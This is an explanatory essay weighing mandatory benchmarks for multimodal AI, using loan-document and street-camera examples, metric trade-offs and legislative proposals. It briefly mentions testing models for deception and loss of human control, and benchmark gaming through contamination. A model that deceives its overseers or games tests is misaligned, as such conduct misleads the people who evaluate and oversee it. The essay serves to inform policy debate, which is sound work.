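# Whether capability benchmarks should be mandatory for deployed multimodal AI models

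## What a benchmark is and what making one mandatory would mean

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used by researchers and companies to compare AI models on a task. Developers advertise their scores when they release a model, and journalists quote them as a measure of progress. Banks and city governments now use AI models on loan files and camera feeds, which has raised the question of whether the law should require such models to be tested on a standard, independently maintained benchmark before deployment, and perhaps to reach a set score on it.

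Multimodal models take in more than one kind of input, such as text together with images, video or audio. For example, a user can give such a model a photograph and type a question about it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call each kind of data a modality, and their examples include text, images and robotic actions.

### Two uses: loan files and camera feeds

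TD Bank Group, a Canadian bank, started using an AI agent on mortgage applications in January 2026. A borrower's file holds a purchase agreement, a government ID, account statements and proof of income, and some of these arrive as blurry phone photos. The agent extracts the relevant details, verifies them, looks for inconsistencies and writes a summary within minutes. A human credit adjudicator then makes the decision. According to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, a human reviewer normally needs 15 hours to do the agent's part of the work.

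The monitoring case comes from Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *Gangdong-gu Builds a Smart and Safe City with AI CCTV* describes a program in one district that checks street camera footage for smoke and for people collapsing or wandering, then alerts control room staff. The city as a whole is spending 27.1 billion won to add generative AI to its camera network. The OECD's *Seoul Deploys Generative AI CCTV to Enhance Urban Safety* (2026) credits the upgrade with spotting a fallen citizen and potential fires and with far fewer false alarms, but the entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no error rates. In Brownsville, Texas, operators can also ask a similar system questions in plain language, according to Kurrant's *Brownsville Taps AI and Private 5G To Build Real-Time Public Safety Platform*.

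The two jobs involve different kinds of mistakes. A model that misreads a digit on a pay stub can misstate a borrower's income. A camera system can miss a collapse, or raise so many false alarms that staff stop checking them.

### From test item to score

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, adopt a common definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability. The dataset comes with reference answers, known in the field as "ground truth". For example, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *FCMBench*, a benchmark of loan documents that tests whether multimodal models can do the work of a credit reviewer. Several of the researchers work at Qifu Technology, a Chinese credit company.

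The researchers created the test items first. Privacy rules kept them from sharing real borrowers' papers, so they invented people, gave each one consistent finances, and produced matching identity cards, bank statements and tax certificates. They printed these documents, and a team of 11 photographed them. Some of the photographs are clean, while others are out of focus, cropped, in shadow or obscured by glare. There are 5,198 images covering 26 types of document, with 13,806 questions about them. The questions are based on interviews with more than 20 senior credit reviewers.

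Every question has a reference answer. One question shows two documents and asks whether they belong to the same person; the reference answer is "no". Another asks for a monthly average over the last six months, and the reference answer is 14,350.

For their metric, Yang and colleagues give credit only for exact matches on values such as ID numbers, addresses and dates, because a compliance officer cannot use an address that is nearly right. Calculated figures may be off by less than 2. Where a question calls for several values, they use a measure called F1, which falls when a model leaves out values or returns wrong ones. They average the results within each type of question, then across seven tasks, to give each model a single score between 0 and 100.

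The evaluation covered 28 models released in 2025 and early 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 65.16, and the average was 44.8. The overall score combines very uneven abilities. The best model scored 95.32 on recognising the type of document in a photograph, but even the strongest models scored below 50 on extracting key information from it, with Gemini 3 Pro at 43.36. A bank that wants to read names and account numbers off statements should give the extraction score more weight than the overall score.

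Branford and Kraft cite four uses of benchmark scores: engineers diagnose their own models, buyers choose between models, operators and regulators judge whether something is ready for use, and researchers study what models can do in general. A legal requirement would rely almost entirely on the judgement of readiness, which most benchmarks were not developed for. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that machine learning evaluation largely compares models with one another, while a high-risk deployment needs evidence about one application in its setting.

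### The model and the system around it

Yang and colleagues gave all 28 models the same prompts and, where they could, kept the models' step-by-step reasoning to a minimum, because credit review has tight time limits. FCMBench therefore tests the model, which is the trained network. A bank or a city deploys a system, which is the model together with its prompts, software, settings and human users.

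The parts of TD's agent that surround the model can change the error rate of the whole system. Generative models are unreliable at arithmetic, so the bank's developers instruct theirs to pass calculations, such as working out a yearly income from one pay stub, to a calculator or spreadsheet. They also give the model definitions of TD's own terms and acronyms, and a library of permitted tools with a note on what each is for. The adjudicator checks the work at the end. A model that fails at income calculations in a benchmark may get them right at TD because a calculator does the arithmetic. The system can also do worse than the model's scores suggest. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people who check an AI model's work can get bored and stop checking carefully, which a benchmark of the model would not measure. TD also declined to say which model the agent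 runs on, so an outsider could not look up its scores.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in its testing guidance that how an evaluator measures a component can change with the context in which the system operates. It runs a separate programme, ARIA, on that basis. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* contrasts ARIA with evaluations built around benchmark scores. ARIA's evaluators combine expert annotation with feedback from human testers, and look at how AI systems perform across varied real-world conditions.

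Anyone drafting a requirement has to decide whether it covers the model or the whole system. If it covers the model, the developer tests it once and every customer can read the result. This is cheap, but it leaves the calculator, the prompts and the adjudicator untested. If it covers the system, each bank has to test its own arrangement, and a common test has to fit all of them. The distinction can also be unclear. One entry in the FCMBench comparison chained two DeepSeek models together, one to read the page and one to reason about it, because the page reader alone could attempt only some of the tasks. FCMBench scored the pair as a single model, at 34.01.

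### Four strengths of obligation

"Mandatory benchmarks" can mean several things, and people who argue about them often have different duties in mind.

The mildest duty is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish the test results it already has but not to run new tests. A developer that never tested its model on loan documents would have no such results to publish.

A stronger duty is self-chosen testing, where the developer or deploying organisation must run a test but decides which one. The EU AI Act works roughly like this, since it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems without specifying a metric or a number. Such a duty ensures that a test takes place, but two banks could meet it with results that can't be compared. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST invited comments on a draft set of voluntary practices until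 the end of March 2026, says that consistent practices for running tests "are only beginning to emerge".

Requiring a common test would be stronger still. The law or a regulator would name one benchmark, and everyone would have to take it and report the score. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) set out in a July road map, is a voluntary example of how this could work. A neutral third party runs models on data that the developers have never seen, uses the same metrics for all of them, and posts the scores publicly. The programme is very new, and NIST's *AITE Overview* lists only three tests, on quantum devices, human genome data and public safety images, and one example model. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect similar results on new data and tasks.

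Buyers can require a common test without legislation. NIST has long tested face recognition software, and Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* reports that a NIST evaluation is "table stakes", if not an explicit condition, for many public and private contracts.

The strictest requirement adds a pass mark, a minimum score below which nobody may deploy the model or system. This goes much further than requiring a common test. If a regulator had required FCMBench scores to be reported for all 28 models, buyers would have had a ranking. With an added pass mark of 70, none of the models could have been deployed.

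Strictly speaking, a benchmark is mandatory only if the rules name it, either as a common test or with a pass mark. Most of the dispute is therefore about these two kinds of requirement.

### Ten thousand clips

Before setting a pass mark, someone has to decide what the score counts. The choice matters most when the system is meant to detect something rare. Suppose a city's cameras produce 10,000 short clips a day, and 10 of them show a real incident. For each clip, a detector either raises an alarm or doesn't.

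If the system catches 9 of the 10 incidents, its recall, the share of real incidents it catches, is 90%. If it also raises an alarm on 1% of the 9,990 clips in which nothing happened, it produces about 100 false alarms a day. The control room then receives about 109 alarms a day, of which 9 are real. The system's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is therefore about 8%.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all clips it judged correctly, is about 99%. A detector that never raises an alarm would score higher, at 99.9%, because it would be right about all 9,990 uneventful clips and wrong about only 10. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly point out that a program that always answered "no" could do about as well as a skin cancer app that claims "99.8% accuracy", because melanoma is so rare in the general population.

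F1, the measure from the loan benchmark, is harder to inflate this way. It is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, and this detector scores about 15 out of 100.

The city can also adjust the detector. Many detectors give each clip a confidence score and raise an alarm when the score reaches a set level, called the decision threshold. NIST (2011) defined it for an earlier video test as a value between 0 and 1 at or above which the system reports the event. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed incidents. The middle column below assumes, for illustration, that a higher threshold cuts recall to 60% and the false alarm rate to 0.1%.

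| | Original threshold | Higher threshold | Never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents caught, out of 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| False alarms a day | about 100 | about 10 | 0 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Precision | about 8% | about 38% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.86% | 99.90% |

Accuracy rises from left to right as the detector catches less. Identity checks involve the same trade-off. The false non-match rate is how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person, and the false match rate is how often it matches pictures of two different people. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other.

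The best column depends on how bad a missed incident is compared with a false alarm, and a test designer has to put a figure on that. NIST (2026) did so in the specification for its public safety test. A model gets three frames from a video and a fixed prompt, and must answer yes or no to whether the frames show evidence of a public safety event. Human annotators watched the scripted videos and supplied the reference labels. NIST assumes that 1% of cases are real events and counts one false alarm as 20 times as bad as one miss. After rescaling, the score is the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate, and lower is better.

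Under that formula, never raising an alarm scores 1. The detector with 90% recall scores 19.9, roughly twenty times worse than doing nothing, and the version with the higher threshold scores about 2.4. Swapping the two weights, so that a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, reverses the ranking without any change to the detector. The original detector then scores about 0.15 and the higher-threshold version about 0.4, while never raising an alarm still scores 1. A dispatcher who worries more about missed emergencies than about wasted minutes would want the second set of weights, and a regulator who made the test compulsory would be choosing the weights for every city that had to use it.

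### Three positions

Supporters of a mandatory benchmark want governments to require that multimodal models be tested on a named, independently maintained benchmark before consequential use, and perhaps reach a pass mark, so that buyers and regulators can compare them on equal terms. Opponents argue that scores are too poor a guide to real performance, and benchmarks too easy to game or outgrow, to justify a legal requirement. Some take a middle position and would require evaluation without naming the test. Developers or deployers would have to show that a system works well enough for its purpose, but could choose how.

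Much of the disagreement is about facts. It is unclear whether a benchmark for reading documents or recognising events measures that ability or something easier, and whether a higher-scoring model would make fewer mistakes on a bank's own files or a city's own camera footage. A test might also become less informative once it is required. Developers would have a strong reason to train on its items and might also do so by accident (contamination), and leading models might soon all score near the top (saturation). Other fields have had legally required pass marks, and their results are evidence for or against trying it here. Someone would also have to write, run and pay for the test, and the candidates include companies whose products would be tested.

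## The case for a required common test

A small bank that wants software to read pay stubs, or a town that wants software to watch its street cameras, has to choose a product largely on the figures vendors publish. Supporters of a required common test doubt that such a buyer could check those figures.

### Testing alone

A credit union that wanted to run its own test of document readers would need something on the scale of FCMBench, with its thousands of photographed documents and questions. Unlike a large lender, a credit union with a handful of loan officers could not afford that, and it would be repeating work that every other small lender also needs.

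Towns would have trouble testing a detector themselves because real incidents are rare. A detector that catches 90 out of 100 real incidents has a measured recall of 90%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. A city with 10 incidents among 10,000 clips a day needs ten days to collect 100 incidents, and somebody has to watch all 100,000 clips to be sure of finding them. A town with one incident a week would need almost two years. A central tester could stage the incidents once, as NIST does with its scripted videos, and every town could use the result.

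Buyers may not even know which model they are getting. A town's purchasing office is unlikely to do better than the professional testers described in DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), who struggled to tell. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had responded. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions for 30 days.

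### One model, two scores

When a filter flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, developers who had connected their own software to the model got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Each evaluator therefore had to decide how to score refusals. The testing company Vals AI published results both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 retried the refused questions. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

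Both numbers are valid, since customers get roughly the first result with the fallback on and roughly the second with it off. But a vendor could truthfully advertise either one, and a buyer comparing two brochures could not tell that the numbers were measured under different rules.

The size of the effect depends on the subject. Vals AI's overall index, which covers a broad mix of work, fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, among the tests that the fallback mainly affected, but gives only a combined score of 89.31% for it. For the next version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 22.90% on SRE Bench, where fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Counting those tasks as failures cuts the score to 10.69%.

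Ordinary choices about test settings can also change a model's score. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) gave ten multimodal models the same multiple-choice questions about images and videos, changing only the instructions around them. They wrote 61 versions of the instructions, including some that were plain, some that were badly punctuated, and some that threatened a penalty for mistakes. The changes in wording shifted accuracy by up to 15% for certain prompts and models.

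The choice of prompt could change which model came out ahead. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o by 58.3% to 53.5% with the simplest prompt. When scores were averaged over the prompts, leaving out the best and worst tenth, GPT-4o led by 57.8% to 57.0%. A buyer who relied on the simplest prompt would have concluded that Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better, although the averaged scores were nearly tied.

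Both of those models date from 2024, and newer ones seem less sensitive to wording on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found no statistically significant effect from varying the prompt and sampling settings for a more recent model on GPQA Diamond. It also reports that developers' own scores on that benchmark match independent runs, which counts against any claim that published scores are generally unusable.

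The differences are larger when a model works as an agent with tools, as TD's mortgage agent does. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, changing only the program that runs the agent shifted the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the same Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on the same coding tasks with unlimited computing resources than under strict limits. The company advises scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points until testers have documented and matched the settings.

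A required common test would use the same prompts, tools, computing limits and treatment of refusals for every model. That would make the scores comparable, but the tester's choices would favour some models over others. Anthropic found, for example, that agents that write lean code do better under tight memory limits, while agents that install heavy tools do better under generous ones. A bank whose own software differs from the tester's would still not know its own error rate, but it would have a fair ranking from which to draw up a shortlist, which it lacks now.

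### Why vendors might not pay for it

Supporters of a required test argue that a vendor gains little by being the first to publish comparable scores voluntarily. Suppose two vendors sell document readers at the same price, and an independent test costs $200,000. If only one vendor pays for the test, it can advertise a score of 82, but buyers can't tell whether its rival would have scored 75 or 90. Meanwhile, the rival can spend its $200,000 on salespeople. If both have to take the test, neither falls behind by paying for it, and buyers can compare their scores. A vendor that expects to do badly has even less reason to volunteer, and may take the test only if the law requires it.

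Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups, made a related complaint to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups cite no study of whether competition leads firms to skip tests, and this part of the case rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

Face recognition is a partial counterexample, since customer pressure is enough to make many vendors take NIST's tests. The incentive problem shrinks once a trusted test exists and enough buyers insist on it. The argument therefore supports creating and funding a common test more strongly than it supports requiring every vendor to take it. A requirement adds most where buyers are small and scattered, or where the vendors with the weakest products are the most likely to skip the test.

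### What crash tests show

Supporters often compare a required AI test to car crash tests. Families aren't expected to crash-test a car before buying it, and one standard test serves all buyers. But the United States tests cars in two ways, which correspond to different kinds of AI rule.

Federal safety standards set a legal minimum for cars. They limit the injury readings from dummies in specified crashes, and a manufacturer may not sell a car that exceeds those limits. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some to check. Because the result is only pass or fail, buyers can't use it to tell which of two legal cars is safer.

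Cars also receive published safety ratings. NHTSA awards up to five stars, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, grades cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Dealers can legally sell a car with a poor grade. But the law requires a new car's window sticker to show NHTSA's stars if the agency has rated it, which is close to a required common test without a pass mark.

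In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), Charles Kahane of NHTSA compared cars' scores in the government's frontal crash test with driver deaths in head-on crashes between two cars whose drivers both wore seat belts. Comparing drivers in the same collision removes most differences in crash severity. After adjusting for car weight and the drivers' age and sex, Kahane found that the driver of a car with a good score had a 20 to 25% lower risk of death than the driver of a car with a poor one.

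The Institute's side-impact grades were more strongly related to deaths. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund, who worked at the Institute, studied drivers whose vehicles were hit on the driver's side in US crashes from 2000 to 2009. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 64% for acceptable vehicles and 49% for marginal ones.

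For every 100 deaths in poor-rated vehicles, similar crashes would cause about 51 deaths in marginal ones, 36 in acceptable ones and 30 in good ones. Most of the gain comes from getting out of the bottom grade, which gives some support to a low pass mark that removes the worst products. Even without a pass mark, published grades led manufacturers to redesign their cars, and by the time the Institute introduced a harder side test in 2021, nearly every new model earned a good grade in the original.

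These are observational studies, and cars with better grades may also be safer in ways that the adjustments miss. Still, a regulator would want this kind of evidence before relying on an AI benchmark. Researchers could link test results to later fatal crashes because the United States keeps a national record of them. Doing the same for AI would require a record, by product, of misread pay stubs and missed collapses.

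### Naming the use

The obvious objection to the comparison is that a car has one stable use, carrying people along roads, and engineers know roughly how it crashes. A general-purpose model can be used both to read pay stubs and to conduct job interviews. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain why this is awkward for product safety law. Conventional risk standards assume a specific intended use, and test the product against that use and its foreseeable misuse. General-purpose models often have no intended purpose, or only a very broad one, so a tester would have to anticipate everything people might do with them.

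A mandate can apply to specific uses of a model, so legislators need not decide whether the model is good in general. Pouget and Zuhdi accept that evaluators can test a system against its intended use when that use is narrow, such as advice on specific clinical conditions. The rule could cover any product sold for extracting income figures from mortgage documents, or for detecting collapsed people in street footage, without requiring the same model to be tested for writing poems.

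European medical law already requires some products to pass a common test. Pouget and Zuhdi describe the European Commission's specification for diagnostic tests for conditions such as HIV or infection with SARS-CoV-2. It sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds a product must exceed. This is a closer legal precedent than crash testing because a diagnostic test, like an AI model, can miss real cases or raise false alarms.

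An HIV test, though, detects a single infection that is the same in every clinic. A system that reads mortgage documents has to handle thousands of layouts, and a bank can change the prompt or swap the model after the test. Limiting the mandate to named uses answers the objection that nobody can test for everything, but the regulator still has to decide how much variety one test must cover and how large a change to a system should require a new test.

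### Costlier tests for fewer models

Another worry is that small developers would struggle to pay for a full set of tests for every model. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes dividing the tests into two tiers. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the study in a collection meant to inform how the Commission applies the EU AI Act. The editors state that the recommendation does not represent the position of the Commission or the Centre.

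In the first tier, every general-purpose model would undergo a fairly cheap set of common capability benchmarks, along with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Experts from several disciplines would set the capability threshold. A model that scored below it and showed no warning signs would generally need no further safety benchmarks.

Models above the threshold would go on to costlier, targeted tests, as would any model intended for a high-risk domain, however weak its general capabilities. Vanschoren gives medical diagnostics and critical infrastructure as examples. Testing by domain matters for document readers and camera systems because a small, cheap model can do real damage in a sensitive job. Vanschoren also wants shared testing infrastructure to spread the cost, and he wants regulators to take an active part in defining the benchmarks. He warns that without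 standard procedures, developers can manipulate results, and scores from different providers may not be comparable.

The proposal only partly supports a required common test. It is meant to help decide which models the EU should class as posing "systemic risk", a label that brings stricter duties. Its second-tier tests cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not measure whether a model can read a bank statement. Vanschoren also thinks that no single score is enough, and wants benchmarks combined with attempts by human experts to make a model misbehave. Lawmakers could use the same structure for loan files, with a cheap common screen for every document reader and a demanding test for those that banks use in lending. They would need different test items.

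### What other advocates would require

The most detailed American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a standardised testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. Before deploying such a system, a developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day.

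The bill sets no pass mark. The department would test for dangers such as deception, loss of human control and use as a weapon, and give the developer a formal report. Much of the testing would be classified, so the bill would do little to help a bank compare products.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published AI safety principles in October 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for the most advanced models, government and outside testers would test them continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers comply. The principles go considerably further than a bill Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in the year, under which NIST's AI centre would develop voluntary testing standards. They are not yet a bill, and the penalties are undecided.

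Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers likewise ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but they do not say whether every model should take the same test. More bills may follow the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the party is preparing legislation to require independent testing of advanced systems.

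All of these American proposals mainly address catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. None would require a vendor to show that its software can read a pay stub or notice a person collapsing in the street. Cantwell's principles come closest because they also address AI in "consequential decisions", a phrase US lawmakers commonly use for matters such as lending and hiring. But the testing duties she describes apply to frontier models.

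## The case against a benchmark in law

A law that required software to pass a test before it could read pay stubs or watch streets would have to set a pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that whether software is "accurate enough" is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide which mistakes matter and how much harm from them is tolerable. If they are right, a legal pass mark would impose one set of values on everyone who uses the software.

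### Four choices behind a score

One example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Before calling it accurate, the developer has to choose metrics, weigh them against each other, measure them on suitable data and set a threshold for acceptance.

Selecting a metric involves a moral choice. Plain accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a needless referral the same weight. The developer could penalize missed cancers more heavily, but would have to specify how much more, and some people object to any numerical trade-off between a patient's death and a clinic's workload.

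Most developers care about more than one metric, so they have to balance them. They can combine recall and precision into an F-score, most commonly F1. The general formula has a parameter that gives more weight to recall or to precision. Its effect isn't proportional, so an auditor who sees only the final score would struggle to tell how much more the developer cared about one than the other. Reporting the two separately is clearer, but whoever sets the pass mark then has to set two and decide how to weigh recall against precision.

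The test data should resemble the patients the software will be used on. Developers usually sample the test set to keep the same mix of, say, men and women as the full dataset. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together takes a very large dataset. A test set with the right share of women and the right share of Black patients can still contain very few Black women, so the score is little evidence of how well the software works for them.

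The acceptance threshold depends on how the software is used. A hospital that uses it to replace dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should expect it to outperform dermatologists. A weaker performance may be enough if family doctors use it as an extra check on everyone else. Even "as good as a human" is ambiguous, since the developer must still choose whether to compare the software with the average doctor or the best one.

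Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" for the EU AI Act, whose high-risk category includes education, law enforcement and MRI scanners. Their conclusion is convincing for a law this broad, but supporters of a mandate would specify a test for each use separately, which might remove much of the difficulty.

### Fifty forged applications

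Naming a single use helps less than one might expect. Suppose lenders want software that spots forged loan applications, and two models are run on a common test of 1,000 applications, 50 of them forged.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries caught, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Genuine applications wrongly flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 32% | 75% |

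Model B has higher accuracy and precision, and model A has higher recall. Model A misses 15 fewer forgeries than model B, but it wrongly flags 85 more genuine applications. Model A is therefore the better choice only if one missed forgery does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as one wrong flag.

For a mortgage lender, a missed forgery might cost $20,000 and a wrong flag $100 of staff time. Mistakes would cost the lender $109,500 with model A and $401,000 with model B. A company that makes small instant loans might lose only $600 on a missed forgery, but $200 on each wrong flag because the applicant goes elsewhere. Mistakes would cost this company $22,000 with model A and $14,000 with model B. The two lenders should therefore buy different models, although both would use them for the same task.

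A pass mark of 95% accuracy would keep the mortgage lender from using model A, and a pass mark of 80% recall would keep the small lender from using model B. If the law required both, neither lender would have a model to use.

The break-even figure also depends on how common forgery is. If only 10 applications in 1,000 are forged and the models' error rates stay the same, model A catches 3 more forgeries than model B and wrongly flags about 89 more genuine applications. Model A is then worth buying only if a missed forgery costs at least about 30 times as much as a wrong flag. A lender for whom it costs 10 times as much should choose model A in the first case and model B in the second, so the share of forgeries a test designer chooses partly determines which model wins.

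The simplest reply is to require the test but drop the pass mark. The tester would publish the number of each kind of mistake at several decision thresholds, and each lender would apply its own costs and forgery rate. This answers the objection to a common test but gives up the strictest form of mandate.

Regulators could also let the pass mark vary by use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) proposes something similar for tests of whether a model refuses illegal requests, with thresholds "calibrated to deployment context". A banking regulator could likewise set one mark for mortgages and another for small loans. But lenders differ within those groups too, and each new category brings the rule closer to letting every lender choose its own mark.

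*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes separate minimums on several measures, so that high accuracy can't make up for a failure elsewhere. But if regulators set the minimums without checking that a product can meet them all at once, they could leave the market empty, as in the forgery example.

A stronger reply is that leaving the choice to lenders is also a value judgement. A family that a model wrongly flags may lose the house it wanted to buy, and the lender's calculation doesn't include that loss. Legislators could reasonably cap wrong flags at, say, 5% of genuine applications, which would rule out model A even for the mortgage lender that saves money by using it. Showing that accuracy is a value judgement therefore doesn't settle who should make it, and a legislature has a better claim than a vendor to decide how much harm applicants should bear.

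### Who writes the test

A regulator that adopts an existing benchmark also adopts its creators' view of what is worth testing. Branford and Kraft object to this on grounds of power. A lab that leads on a popular benchmark gains prestige, citations and public trust. As models grow, competing takes more computing power and more engineers, so these rewards go increasingly to well-funded companies. These companies also create a growing share of the popular benchmarks, so researchers elsewhere have to work on the tasks the companies chose or risk being overlooked.

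Branford and Kraft borrow the idea of structural injustice from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. It means harm that arises when many people follow normal practice and nobody intends the result. They call this injustice avoidable because the largest labs could change the practice and haven't, but they don't accuse most researchers of bad faith.

One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation, and the two organisations kept this secret until OpenAI released o3, a model it advertised partly on its FrontierMath results. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Another example is that most popular benchmarks for language models are in English, so a developer that pays for data in a less common language gains nothing on the leaderboards that customers and journalists read.

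The same could happen in lending. If large banks helped write a required test, it would probably contain the documents their customers bring. A credit union whose members are paid in cash and keep handwritten records would learn little from it.

Branford and Kraft want regulators to replace general calls for benchmarking with evaluation that is local, specific to a use and repeated over time. They also want regulators to provide places where the people affected can contest the results. Such evaluation would catch the credit union's problem, but Branford and Kraft don't explain how a small organisation would pay for it, and a small town would still have too few incidents to measure how well its detector works.

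The critics' case is philosophical, and their evidence comes from leaderboards that no law requires. Developers can now choose which scores to advertise, and a regulator with its own public test could even take that choice away. Whether it would in practice depends on who designs the test and who sits on the committee that revises it.

### Building for the test

Once a law requires a test, vendors have good reason to work on whatever the test covers. If the law required FCMBench, which contains 26 types of document, vendors would gain little by improving their software on other types. Branford and Kraft fear a similar effect on research as a whole, because work that doesn't improve a recognised score, such as a study of how a system affects one neighbourhood, struggles to get attention.

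Supporters want vendors to respond to the test, up to a point. Crash-test grades led carmakers to redesign their vehicles, apparently for the better, and a lending test would be similarly useful if it pushed vendors to build models that read blurry pay stubs correctly. This pressure becomes harmful when the test poorly represents the work, and researchers have found that many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that if models can score well on a test because it is too easy or was in their training data, a regulator who relies on it may approve systems whose abilities and risks differ from what the score implies.

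A benchmark written into a statute is harder to replace than one chosen by a regulator. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for offensive language, relies on an outside tool, the Perspective API, to score each answer. According to Branford and Kraft, researchers came to treat this scoring method as the standard measure of toxicity despite the tool's known biases, and the tool will soon shut down. Researchers can switch to another benchmark, but if a statute required this one, developers would be legally bound to run a test they could no longer score until the legislature changed the law.

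Industry groups make a broader version of the lock-in argument. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) urged EU legislators to postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements first and reform their substance separately. The trade body warned that doing both at once, under time pressure, would "lock in avoidable design flaws for years to come". The warning concerned the Act's rules in general, and the group's members would benefit from a delay.

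The usual answer is to keep the test out of the statute. A legislature can require "the test currently designated by the regulator" and let the regulator revise the items, the metrics and the pass mark. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a similar certification scheme, whose thresholds change through "structured update cycles". This deals with the legal obstacle, but the regulator would still need the money and staff to write new items, and would have to resist vendors who had built their products around the old ones.

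### A passed test as a legal shield

Opponents also worry that a passing score would make a poor system look safe. The best evidence comes from software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software compares how well the DNA in a crime-scene sample can be explained with and without the suspect as a contributor. Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory must test it in-house, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out how.

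*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examined five public reports of laboratories' tests of DNA-analysis software. It found that all five could count as compliant with the standard for these tests, yet the laboratories consistently fell short of its purpose. The standard's drafters wanted each laboratory to find the conditions in which the software fails, such as samples that mix DNA from too many people, and to stop using it in those conditions. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details that an outside expert would need to check their conclusions.

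Judges may still take compliance as a sign of quality. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court found that one program complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting its results. If a document reader misstated a borrower's income, the bank's lawyers could similarly cite its passing score, even though that score came from other people's documents.

Some US laws already reward companies for following recognised standards. Texas offers an affirmative defence to companies that follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar recognised framework, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a review for the Future of Privacy Forum. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even when the alleged facts are true. These frameworks describe how to manage risk and contain no benchmark or pass mark. Courts also use industry standards to judge whether a company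 took reasonable care, even where no AI statute tells them to.

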